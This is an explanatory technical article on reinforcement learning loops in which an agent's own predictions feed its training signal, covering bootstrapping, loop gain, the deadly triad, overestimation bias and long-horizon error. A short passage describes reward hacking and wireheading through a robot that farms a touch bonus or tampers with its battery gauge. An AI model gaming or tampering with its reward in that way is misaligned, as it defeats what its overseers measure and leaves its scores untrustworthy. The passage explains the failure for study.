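# Training signals computed from an agent's own predictions, and the self-reinforcing loops they create

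## How an agent's predictions enter its training signal

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the simplest case, the agent acts, the environment returns a number as the reward, and a learning rule adjusts the agent's behaviour. Most working systems train partly on numbers the agent has computed itself, such as its forecast of later reward, a bonus for surprise, the outcome of an imagined episode, or a grade for its own answer. This lets an agent learn when outside feedback is scarce, but it also means that a wrong prediction can become part of the signal that should correct it, creating a feedback loop in which the error reinforces itself.

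### The parts of a reinforcement learner

A robot moves along a corridor of three cells, with a charger just beyond the third. The *state* is the robot's situation, which here is the cell it is in. An *action* is a move it can make, either forward or back. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the robot to accumulate. It is 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for anything else.

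What the robot should care about is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount makes a short route to a reward worth more than a long one. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

A *value function* is the agent's learned prediction of its return from a state, or from a state and an action. With γ = 0.9, the correct values in the corridor are 1 for the third cell, 0.9 for the second and 0.81 for the first. The robot observes rewards, nearly all of them zero, but not these values, which it has to estimate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls.

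Some agents also learn a *world model*, a simulator that predicts what follows from an action, such as that moving forward from the second cell leads to the third. A real robot receives camera images rather than cell numbers, so its network compresses each image into a *latent state*, an internal list of numbers that it uses to make predictions.

The last part is the *reward model*, a learned function that predicts the reward an outcome deserves. Designers need one when nobody can write the reward as a formula. If the owner wants the robot to park neatly, for example, people compare pairs of parking attempts, and a network learns a score that reproduces their judgments. Reward models for language models are trained in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which a pretrained network represents a prompt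 x and a response y as a latent state φ(x, y), which is multiplied by learned weights η to give a single number, r = η·φ(x, y). In a model such as LLaMA 7B, φ has 4,096 entries.

### Targets, rewards and imagined experience

A prediction can enter training as the *target* towards which the agent adjusts another prediction. The standard rule for learning values, temporal-difference learning, works like this:

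V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state and η now stands for the learning rate, the fraction of the gap that each update closes. The robot starts with all values at zero and η = 1. On its first successful trip, it moves from the third cell to the charger and receives a reward of 1, so V(third) becomes 1. On the next trip, it moves from the second cell to the third. It receives no reward, but V(second) rises to 0.9 because the target contains the estimate for the third cell. One trip later, V(first) becomes 0.81. Training a prediction towards a target that contains a prediction by the same agent is called *bootstrapping*. If V(third) had wrongly been 2, the same update would have raised V(second) to 1.8.

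A prediction can also serve as the *reward itself*. Designers who want the robot to explore may give it a bonus equal to the error in its forecast of the next camera image. This is an *intrinsic reward*, meaning one computed from the agent's own predictions or uncertainty, with no reference to the task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a counterpart for language models, in which the model samples several answers to one question and an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote, turns them into a reward-like signal. An error in the reward is more serious than one in a target, because it changes what the agent is aiming at and nothing in the training objective marks it as wrong. A wrong target distorts the estimate of how much reward is coming, but real rewards can still expose the error.

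Finally, predictions can supply the *experience* an agent trains on. The robot practises in its world model and trains on imagined drives as if they had happened. If the model has an open door where the building has a wall, the robot learns to drive at the wall, even if every later calculation is correct. Language models do something similar when they train on solutions they wrote themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a class of language-model methods in which the model generates "its own training data, rewards, or teacher signal", a division close to the one used here.

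One agent can combine all of these methods. It may simulate a drive, add a bonus for novelty, stop the drive after a few steps, and use a value estimate for the rest.

### How the loop closes

A prediction in the training signal creates a loop only if training on that signal changes the next signal. If a frozen network fitted to human verdicts scores the robot's parking, errors in its scores do not grow through retraining, because the robot's parking never changes the network.

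*Shared parameters* provide the most direct path. The same network produces both the estimate and the target, so adjusting one moves the other, which Murphy describes as the network "chasing its own tail". Suppose the robot trains only on moves from the second cell to the third, and the two cells look alike on camera. An update that raises the estimate for the second cell by 0.1 also raises the estimate for the third by 0.08. The target for the second cell, which is 0.9 times the estimate for the third, then rises by 0.072. Further updates raise the estimates again, but by less each time, until they level off. Suppose instead that the network responds more strongly to the third cell, so that the same update raises its estimate by 0.12. The target then rises by 0.108, more than the rise that caused it, and the estimates grow without limit even though the robot has never received a reward.

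An agent's predictions also affect its training signal less visibly, by determining *which data it collects*. Suppose the robot can take either of two corridors, and one unlucky trip leaves it with a low estimate of the reward in the left-hand one. Its policy then always picks the right-hand corridor, so it gets no new data about the left-hand one and the low estimate stays. If the estimate were too high instead, the robot would take that corridor and correct the estimate from the rewards it received. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) collects examples from automated decision-making: hiring algorithms learn only about the people a firm hired, and predictive policing systems register crime only where police patrol.

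Good calibration before deployment does not remove the problem. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) uses the term "Action Error" for the performance lost when a network trained offline takes over control and changes the states it meets. One model in the paper distorted the amplitude once deployed, even though it had identified its system without bias.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) gives a precise test for when a scoring error has turned into a loop of this kind. The agents in question store past solutions together with a score they assigned themselves, and consult the high-scoring ones later. Write b for the inflation of a memory's score, n for how often the agent reuses it, and U = 0 for a memory that is in fact useless. The conditions are

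E[b | U = 0] > 0 and Cov(b, n | U = 0) > 0.

If only the left-hand condition holds, the scores are too high, but this may have no further effect. If the covariance is also positive, the most overrated wrong memories influence the most future decisions, and those decisions can lead to more overrated wrong memories.

Sometimes an agent's choices change the content of its data as well as which data it receives. A lender who predicts default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls such a loop self-fulfilling. The loop is hard to detect because the records are accurate and the prediction came true.

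*Actions that change the measurement* also close the loop. Suppose the robot's reward comes from a battery gauge that its arm can reach. The robot can then raise the reading without charging the battery. Pagan and colleagues distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the observable features that stand in for them. For example, a loan applicant who opens several credit lines may improve the features without becoming better able to repay. The extreme case in the theoretical literature is the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. More data helps a robot that has neglected a corridor, but it doesn't help here if it all comes through the same gauge.

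The literature often calls these failures *reward hacking* or *wireheading*. Reward hacking means scoring high on the implemented reward without achieving what that reward was meant to measure. For example, a robot that gets a bonus for touching the charger might touch it, back off and touch it again all day. Wireheading is reward hacking in which the agent changes how its reward is measured or computed, as when the robot tampers with the gauge.

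### Loop gain

How much damage a loop does depends mainly on one number. Let x be the error in a prediction, let c be a fresh error that enters at every round of training, and let g be the share of the old error that returns in the next training target. Then each round performs

x ← c + g·x

The share g is the *loop gain*. If |g| is below one, x settles at c/(1 − g). With c = 0.1 and g = 0.9, x rises from 0.1 to 0.19 to 0.271 and approaches 1.0, ten times the error added each round. If g is above one, x grows without limit. The table starts from x = 0 and uses c = 0.1 throughout.

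| Loop gain g | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 50 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 3.95 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.59 | 116 | never |

An error in the starting guess is multiplied by g each round, so with g = 0.9 and c = 0, about a third of it remains after ten rounds and half a per cent after fifty, but a bias that the training process renews every round never disappears. Loops with gains of 0.9 and 1.1 also do not look dramatically different after ten rounds, which is a reason to distrust short experiments.

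For value estimates the gain is, in the basic case, the discount factor. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) writes the relation as

Δ(s, a) = ε(s, a) + γ·E[Δ(s′, a′)]

where Δ is the distance of a value estimate from the truth and ε is the local error, the mismatch between the estimate and its one-step target. This is the same equation with ε for c and γ for g. It has an uncomfortable consequence. With γ = 0.9, a largest local error of 0.1 is compatible with a largest value error of anything from about 0.05, if the errors alternate in sign and cancel, to 1.0, if they all point the same way. The local error is the one that training drives down, and it can be small while the values are badly off.

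*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) quantifies how a longer horizon amplifies reward errors and increases computing time. An error in the reward can grow in the value by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. On random problems with fifty states, bringing the error below 0.001 took 81 rounds of updates at γ = 0.9 and 13,097 at γ = 0.999.

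The corridor example shows how the gain can exceed one even though γ does not. The gain there was γ multiplied by how strongly an update to one cell also changes the next. This gave 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the case that died out and 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 in the case that ran away. In most real systems, the gain changes as the network changes, and some limit usually keeps the growth finite.

### Why designers build such loops anyway

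An agent's predictions usually enter its training signal because *outside evidence*, meaning a reward, label or check whose content does not depend on those predictions, is scarce or delayed. Murphy describes problems in which the reward is zero for almost all states and actions, so the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it happens to reach the goal. Outside evidence may also come late. An agent that bootstraps can learn from every step, while one that does not must wait until the episode ends, and the return it then receives is noisy because it sums the results of many chance events.

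Outside evidence costs money. Robots, for example, wear out, which is one reason to have them practice in a world model. Liu and colleagues note that good written demonstrations for language models are expensive and slow to collect, and that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A reward model can apply those comparisons to many more answers than anyone could read. Self-evaluation further reduces the need for human annotation, but early flaws can compound. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) includes among these flaws models' tendency to prefer their own outputs when they act as judges, which self-rewarding training amplifies.

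A loop is not a fault in itself. If the robot stays on a charger that gives a reward of 0.1 at every step forever, then with γ = 0.9 its value estimate follows x ← 0.1 + 0.9x and settles at 1.0, which is exactly right. The same arithmetic turned a small recurring error into a large one earlier, but here the constant term c is the true reward rather than an error.

A stable loop can either drive users away or correct a bias, so it is also not enough to ask whether a loop settles. Pagan and colleagues simulated both cases in a recommender system for 1,000 users in two groups. In one run, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current share of the platform. The group with lower average interest in the recommended item shrank from 504 members to 89 and stayed at that size. In another run, the system initially underestimated one group's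 interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but each round brought in accurate new information about what users wanted, and the bias fell to roughly zero.

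## Value estimates trained on value estimates

### Temporal-difference learning

The most common loop of this kind comes from temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton described in 1988. The method uses the fact that the return from the current step equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step.

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

Averaging both sides over everything that can happen under a fixed policy gives an equation for the true values, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]. An agent can't use this equation directly, because it knows neither the average nor the true value of the next state. Temporal-difference learning replaces the average with the one step the agent has just observed, and the true V(s′) with the agent's current estimate. The gap that remains is the *temporal-difference error*:

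δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The update rule from the previous section closes a fraction η of this gap.

Suppose the corridor robot starts with all its estimates at zero, uses γ = 0.9, and closes half of each gap as it drives past. Its estimates then change as follows.

| After trip | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
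| 5 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Correct value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The reward's effect on the estimates moves back one cell per trip, so the first cell's estimate stays at zero until the third trip. In a corridor of a thousand cells, it would stay at zero until the thousandth trip.

These estimates converge because each full round of updates shrinks the largest error in the table. Call that error e. Every target is a real reward plus γ times an estimate that is off by at most e, so the target is off by at most γe. After an update, the error in that cell is at most (1 − η)e + ηγe, which equals [1 − η(1 − γ)]e. With η = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.95e, so the largest error shrinks by at least 5% each time the robot has updated every cell. The argument fails at γ = 1, because the bound no longer shrinks. If rewards are random, the same reasoning applies to the averages,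 and η has to fall gradually for the noise to die out.

The proof applies when each state has its own table entry and the agent keeps updating all of them, no matter how often it updates one state compared with another. The agent can therefore learn the table's values from data that some other policy collected.

### When one update moves two estimates

A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so it can't keep a table of values for every image. Practical agents instead compute values with a neural network, which applies what it learns in one state to similar states. This is called *function approximation*, and it removes the global convergence guarantee that tables allow. Rawat lists this among the practical weaknesses of reinforcement learning.

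John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a very small example of the problem in 1997, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses it to introduce its experiments. A single weight w determines the estimated values of two states, which are w for the first and 2w for the second. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. The first state leads to the second, and the agent trains only on that transition.

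With γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, and its current estimate is w, so the gap is 0.8w. With a step size of 0.1, each update adds 0.08w, which multiplies w by 1.08. After 30 updates, w is ten times its starting value, and after 100 it is about 2,200 times. In the terms of the previous section, the loop gain is 1.8. A smaller step size only slows the growth, and w diverges for any γ above one half.

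If the agent also trains on the second state, and the episode ends there, the target for that state is 0 and the gap is −2w. The second state's value changes twice as fast as w does, so the update is 0.1 × (−2w) × 2 = −0.4w, which multiplies w by 0.6. One update on each state multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 ≈ 0.65, so w quickly goes to zero with repeated updates.

This fix depends on the episode ending. In the original example, the second state mostly leads back to itself. Ignoring the small chance of leaving, the second state's target is 1.8w and its gap is −0.2w, so an update there multiplies w by only 0.96. One update in each state multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.96 = 1.04, so w still grows. But an agent acting in this environment would spend many steps in the second state for each visit to the first. Two updates in the second state for every one in the first are just enough to make w shrink, since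 1.08 × 0.96² = 0.995.

Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook calls this combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and *off-policy* data the *deadly triad*. Data is off-policy when the policy being evaluated would not have produced it in the same proportions. Removing any one of the three stops the growth in the example. If each state has its own entry, raising the first state's value doesn't change the second's. If the target is the observed return of zero, each update multiplies w by 0.9. If each state appears in the data as often as the policy visits it, the corrections outweigh the growth.

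### How deadly the triad was in practice

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games from the screen, and it contains the whole triad. It estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. *Q-learning* trains this estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. DQN does so with a neural network, on a store of old experience that earlier versions of its policy collected. It nevertheless learned to play many of the games well, and van Hasselt and colleagues set out to explain why.

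"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" reports more than 57,000 training runs of DQN variants, covering 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, with three runs of each. The settings varied the form of the target, the number of observed rewards before the bootstrapped estimate, the size of the network, and how strongly training favoured transitions with large errors. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. A run whose estimates exceeded that limit counted as a *soft divergence*.

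No run diverged without limit, but soft divergence was common, occurring in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves similarly when it has one more adjustable parameter, as its values first appear to explode and then settle at zero.

For plain Q-learning, the share of runs with soft divergence varied like this:

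| What varied | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rewards before bootstrapping | 1 step: 94% | 10 steps: 21% |
| Preference for transitions with large errors | none: 52% | strongest: 77% |
| Network size | small: 53% | larger: 67% |

The first two rows fit the theory. Less frequent bootstrapping weakens the loop, and favouring some transitions over others makes the data more off-policy. The third row surprised the researchers, who had expected larger networks to behave more like lookup tables. This result is probably weak evidence about current systems, since the largest network tested had two convolutional layers and 512 hidden units. The larger networks played best even though their value estimates were more extreme.

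Agents with unrealistic value estimates generally played worse, but some Q-learning agents had estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well. An agent picks actions by comparing their estimates, so inflated estimates do little harm if they still rank the actions in the same order.

One remedy for this kind of runaway growth is a *target network*, a copy of the value network that supplies the targets and stays frozen between refreshes. In the two-state example, let w′ be the frozen weight. The target is then fixed at 1.8w′, so w approaches that value and stops. At the next refresh, w′ takes this higher value and the process repeats. The experiments refreshed the copy after roughly every 625 updates. Over that many updates, w would grow 1.8-fold with a target network and by a factor of about 10²¹ without one. The weight still diverges with a target network, but in a real system the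 delay gives other data time to pull the estimates back before they re-enter the targets.

*Normalisation* limits how much an update to one state's value changes another's. In the example, the second state's value responds twice as strongly to w as the first state's. Suppose instead that a network scales each state's feature vector to length one and computes values as a weighted sum of the features. An update that raises one state's value can then raise another's by at most the same amount. For a single transition, the gain is at most γ, and the estimates converge. With many transitions at once, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but normalisation still removes the most direct way for the gain to exceed one. In 2021, Florin Gogianu and colleagues applied a related method to Q-networks, *spectral normalisation*, which limits how sharply a layer's output can change with its input.

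### The bias of the best-looking action

Q-learning has another fault, which remains even when its estimates are stored in a table. Its target includes the highest of several estimates, and the highest estimate is likely to be too high. Suppose a state has ten actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate has its own random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates will then average about 1.54. With two actions the average is 0.56, and with a hundred it is 2.5.

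Bootstrapping multiplies this. Suppose every state is like this one and every round of training brings fresh errors of the same size. Let B be the average overestimate across all state-action pairs. The maximum in the next state is then too high by B + 1.54, and the target by γ times that, so the overestimate settles where

B = γ(B + 1.54)

This gives B ≈ 13.9 at γ = 0.9 and B ≈ 152 at γ = 0.99, even though every true value is zero. The loop is stable because its gain, γ, is less than 1, but it converges to the wrong values.

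This is called *maximisation bias*, and it arises because the agent uses the same estimates both to pick an action and to value it. *Double Q-learning*, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and trains them on different experience. To update Q₁, the agent uses Q₁ to pick the best action in the next state and Q₂ to evaluate it. If the errors in Q₂ are independent of those in Q₁, the estimated value of the chosen action in the ten-action example is right on average. When the actions differ in value, the method can underestimate the value of the best action, because the action chosen using Q₁ is sometimes a worse one.

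Double DQN, the version that became standard in deep learning, trains only one network and uses the target network for the second estimate. Because the target network is an older copy of the same network, the two share most of their errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) measured the effect on the same 57 Atari games by comparing predicted values with the returns the agent then achieved. Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge.

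Deep Double Q-learning trains two value functions that supply each other's targets and learn from separate samples of the stored experience. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of 57 Atari games and played better in 47. Its score relative to a human player, averaged over the middle half of results, was 31% higher than Double DQN's.

The two functions in this design share most of one network. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each its own network, overestimation fell further and often turned into underestimation, but the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Also giving each network its own store of experience reduced overestimation again but substantially harmed play. Making the estimators independent evidently removes bias, but it also takes away shared data and features that help a network learn, so lower bias is a poor indicator of a better agent.

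Overestimation can also come from the way a network generalises across states. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes one such loop. Q-networks typically process the screen with shared layers and then compute each action's value in a separate output. Suppose the agent moves left and scores a point. The update raises the value of moving left in the current state, and also in the next state, because the two screens look similar. Moving left is now more likely to have the highest estimated value in the next state, which raises the target for moving left in the current one.

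If the agent repeatedly replays this one transition and the same action always has the highest estimated value, the estimate follows Q ← r + γQ and approaches r/(1 − γ). With a reward of one point and γ = 0.99, the limit is 100. This would be correct for an agent that scores a point at every step forever, like the robot parked on its charger in the previous section, but here the agent scored only one point.

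To look for the loop, Chen and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Alien, which has 18 actions, and counted how often the action it rated best in the next state was the one it had just taken. If the best-rated action were random, this would happen about 1.8 times in each batch of 32. Throughout training, the count stayed well above what they regarded as normal. But repeating an action is often correct, for example when a character is halfway down a corridor, so the high count is weaker evidence of the loop than it may seem.

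To test a remedy for this self-reinforcement, Chen and colleagues barred the target from reusing the same action after any transition with a positive reward. This clearly improved play on Alien, where rewards are frequent. It made little difference on Amidar, BankHeist and Breakout, and the agent sometimes did slightly better without it. The researchers suggest that where rewards are rare, some self-reinforcement helps by strengthening a weak signal. The loop looks real in one of the four games, and the evidence doesn't support preventing self-reinforcement everywhere.

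### Data the agent cannot add to

As in the two-corridor example in the previous section, an agent that acts on its highest estimate corrects its optimistic errors but not its pessimistic ones, so a pessimistic error can do more harm over time. Suppose one route is worth 1.0 and another 0.8, and the robot wrongly rates the second at 1.5. Each trip closes half the gap between the estimate and the true value, so after two trips the estimate is 0.975 and the robot switches to the better route, having lost 0.4 in total. If its only mistake is instead to rate the first route at 0.5, it takes the second route every day and loses 0.2 each time.

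Designers compensate by making the agent occasionally act at random, but how much this helps depends on how often it does so. In the Atari experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues, the agent chose at random 1% of the time. At that rate, in a game with 18 actions, it randomly tries a given underrated action about once every 1,800 steps. It will almost never stumble on a plan that requires several underrated actions in a row.

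In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log and can't try actions, so it can't test for either kind of error. The target uses the highest estimated value among the available actions, which favors overestimates. Suppose the log shows only one of ten actions in each state, and the network has correctly learned that this action is worth 1.0. The other nine are worth 0, but the network has no data on them, and its estimates have unit-normal errors. In about 79% of states, it values at least one of the nine above 1.0. The target then uses that mistaken estimate, and later updates pass the error back to earlier states. This is called *extrapolation error*. More data from the same source doesn't fix it, because the same actions are still missing, and longer training spreads it.

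The natural remedy is *pessimism*, which means deliberately estimating low where data is scarce. A simple version trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate for each action. In the earlier example of ten worthless actions, with independent errors, this reduces the average maximum from 1.54 to about 0.67, and the overestimate at γ = 0.9 from 13.9 to about 6. Double Q-learning does better in that example because its bias is zero. The advantage of taking the lower estimate is that it tends to reduce the values of unfamiliar actions most, since the two networks tend to disagree most about them. Both methods fail when the networks make the same mistake.

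*Conservative Q-learning*, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions the network rates highly and raises the values of actions in the log. This makes untried actions less likely to set the training target. Other methods fit a model to the logged behaviour and take the maximum only over actions that this model proposes.

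All of these keep the agent close to what the log contains. If the best action never appears there, a pessimistic agent won't find it, and it cannot learn offline that it was too cautious. This limitation is usually acceptable when the log is fixed. Pessimism does more harm to an agent that can still explore, because its low estimates keep it away from the experience that would raise them. Nagarajan and colleagues likewise note that overestimation can help or harm an agent, depending on the situation.

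### Values that no single policy can reach

Value errors can arise even without noise or missing data. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) found in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* that Q-learning can base its value estimates on combinations of action choices that the network cannot represent together. They call the resulting error *delusional bias*.

Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. Action 2 moves one state forward, and in the fourth state it ends the episode with a reward of 2. Action 1 ends the episode with nothing, except in the first state, where it pays 0.3 and has a 10% chance of jumping to the fourth state instead of ending. A simple function with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, has to represent all the values:

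| State | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | θ₂ | 0.8θ₁ |
| Second | 0 | 0.8θ₁ |
| Third | 0 | −θ₁ |
| Fourth | θ₂ | −θ₁ |

The ideal plan is to take action 2 everywhere, for a reward of 2. But action 2 gets the higher estimate in the second state only if θ₁ is positive, and in the third only if θ₁ is negative, so no setting of the weights produces this plan. The best plan the function can express is to take action 1 in the first state and, if a chance jump leads to the fourth state, action 2 there. This plan is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, and the weights θ₁ = −2 and θ₂ = 0.5 produce it.

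Q-learning doesn't find these weights. In the third state, the target for action 2 includes the high value of the fourth state, and fitting it pushes θ₁ down. In the second state, the target for action 2 includes the high value of the third state, and fitting it pushes θ₁ up, which lowers the third-state estimate that the target was based on. When half of its moves are random, the agent settles at θ₁ ≈ −0.235 and θ₂ ≈ 0.279. In the fourth state, it then estimates a slightly higher value for action 1 (0.279) than for action 2 (0.235). The agent therefore gives up the reward of 2 whenever it reaches that state, and its policy earns 0.3.

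Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning reaches the best available policy if it skips the inconsistent updates. The function could already represent a good policy, so the fault lay in the targets. Double Q-learning does not correct this fault, because chance overestimates do not cause it. The same fault can make values diverge or produce what the paper calls a discounting paradox. In one of the paper's examples, an agent trained to maximize reward over the whole future ends up with a lower total reward than an agent trained to maximize only the next step's reward.

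The exact remedy stores each value with the list of action choices that the value depends on. When an update would combine values whose choices no setting of the weights can produce together, the algorithm uses a different combination. Lu and colleagues prove that this removes the bias and finds the best policy the weights can express. The number of lists stays manageable in theory, but the algorithm stores its values in a table, so it can't be used on problems like Atari games.

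*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) offers a practical approximation that adds a penalty to ordinary Q-learning. It records which action each earlier target assumed, and the penalty grows with how far the value of any other action in that state now exceeds that of the assumed action. The full method also trains several candidate networks with different assumed actions and searches among them. The full method improved results on a variety of Atari games, sometimes dramatically, and the penalty alone helped both standard and double Q-learning.

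How much delusional bias matters in large modern networks remains uncertain. Every network of fixed size has some set of choices it can't make together, but in a large network these conflicts may rarely affect the choices that matter. The Atari gains are some evidence that the bias matters, but a penalty that discourages a network from changing its preferred actions could also steady training for other reasons.

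### Whether bootstrapping limits long tasks

Supervised learning, in which a network learns from fixed correct answers, tends to improve steadily with more data. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might not improve this way if errors in value estimates accumulate with every bootstrapped step. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using up to a billion recorded transitions per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. The four tasks were simulated robot problems, such as rearranging eight cubes or steering a humanoid through a giant maze. To avoid extrapolation error, the researchers made sure the data covered the relevant situations and removed goals that lay outside it.

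None of four standard offline methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the eight-cube task. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as data increased. Using a network with 591 million parameters, 35 times larger than the default, improved performance on some tasks but didn't solve them.

A simpler experiment isolated the role of bootstrapping. In the *combination lock*, an agent must choose the correct one of two actions in each of H states in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. Park and colleagues compared a method that bootstraps after every step with one that adds up 64 observed rewards before bootstrapping, for locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The two had similar temporal-difference errors, but the one-step method's value estimates were much further from the true values,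 and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, a study from November 2026, explain how both measurements can be true. Without discounting, and with a known value at the end, the relation between local errors and value errors from the previous section becomes a plain sum:

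εₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_{H−1}

If the terms are independent and have a typical size of 0.1, their sum over 4,096 steps has a typical size of 0.1 × √4096 = 6.4. If they all have the same sign, the sum's size is about 410.

On the combination lock, the error of one-step learning rose by three orders of magnitude when the lock grew from 512 to 4,096 states. Accumulation alone can't explain this increase, because a sum of equally large errors grows at most eightfold when it has eight times as many terms. The one-step errors must have grown as well. Part of the increase may come from unfinished learning, since all the runs had the same million updates and one-step learning carries information back only one transition at a time.

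The obvious remedy is a longer return, with n observed rewards before the estimate:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

The target now multiplies any error in the last term by γⁿ. Song, Park and Lee (2026) analyse a closely related method in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, which treats h consecutive actions as one decision. They find that this reduces the factor by which errors accumulate from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ). At γ = 0.99 and h = 10, the factor falls from 100 to about 10.

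The price is that a longer return contains whatever the recorded agent did next. If it made a good first move and then took a wrong turn, the return blames the first move for the detour. Xu and colleagues put the two effects into one approximate formula for the error at the start of a task of H steps:

error² ≈ (H/n)·L + (1 − 1/n)²·H²·A²

L is the average squared error against the n-step target, and A is how far the recorded actions fall short of the policy's own on average. If H = 1,000 and L = 0.01, the error is about 3.2 with n = 1. With n = 10, it falls to 1.3 if A = 0.001 but rises to 9.1 if A = 0.01. On the combination lock, 64-step returns did well on clean data, but their estimates diverged once 12% of the recorded sequences contained a mistake.

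Two methods from 2026 try to keep the benefits of longer returns without their drawbacks. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps the one-step target and uses the recorded sequence only to limit the estimates. The best policy must do at least as well as the recorded actions did, so if a recorded trip earned a discounted return of 0.81 from some point and the estimate there is 0.5, the method pushes the estimate up. If the estimate is 0.9, it is consistent with the trip, and the method leaves it alone. A matching rule pushes down later estimates that are too high to fit with earlier ones. The approach outperformed both one-step and longer returns across a range of robot tasks. In a random environment, however, a lucky trip can earn more than the best policy earns on average, and the method then pushes the estimate too high.

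Xu and colleagues instead decide at each step whether to extend the return. Their method draws a few alternative actions from a model of the recorded behaviour, and continues through the recorded action only if that action's estimated value is at least as high as that of every alternative. On six groups of long simulated tasks, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 49% for a fixed eight-step return and 62% for the method of Abraham and colleagues. Without the check, the same long returns gave the worst average result of any temporal-difference variant in the comparison. With the check, the method bootstrapped after a single step in 77% of cases and never went beyond six steps.

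Bootstrapping error therefore limits performance on long tasks, at least in one-step learning from recorded data, but it isn't the only limit. In Park and colleagues' experiments, one of the four methods that failed on the eight-cube task only imitates the recorded behaviour and uses no value estimates. Success on that task required splitting the policy into one part that chooses intermediate goals and another that pursues them. Longer returns improved results on many of the tasks, but only a method that combined them with a split policy made real progress on all four tasks, and no method reached a 100% success rate on all of them.

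The check in Xu and colleagues' method also has a weakness, which they acknowledge, because it relies on the value network's own ranking of the actions. If the network underrates a good recorded action, the method cuts the return at that point and bootstraps from the network's estimate, discarding the observed rewards that could have shown the ranking was wrong.

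## Credit assignment when a forecast is counted as a reward

The value errors in the previous section arose in training targets, where real rewards could still reveal them. A forecast can do more harm when it is counted as a reward. If an agent gets a reward for standing next to the charger because charging is likely to follow, it may never move onto the charger. Distinguishing states that are good in themselves from states that only make a good outcome likely is part of *credit assignment*, the problem of deciding which steps deserve credit for a result.

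Put the corridor robot in the third cell and let it either drive onto the charger or wait. Driving on pays 1 and ends the episode, and waiting pays nothing. The robot's value estimate for the cell currently stands at 0.9, a little below the correct 1. Now suppose a designer who wants faster learning pays out that estimate as a reward for every step the robot waits there. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever collects

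0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9

Finishing collects 1, so a robot that learns this reward perfectly never charges.

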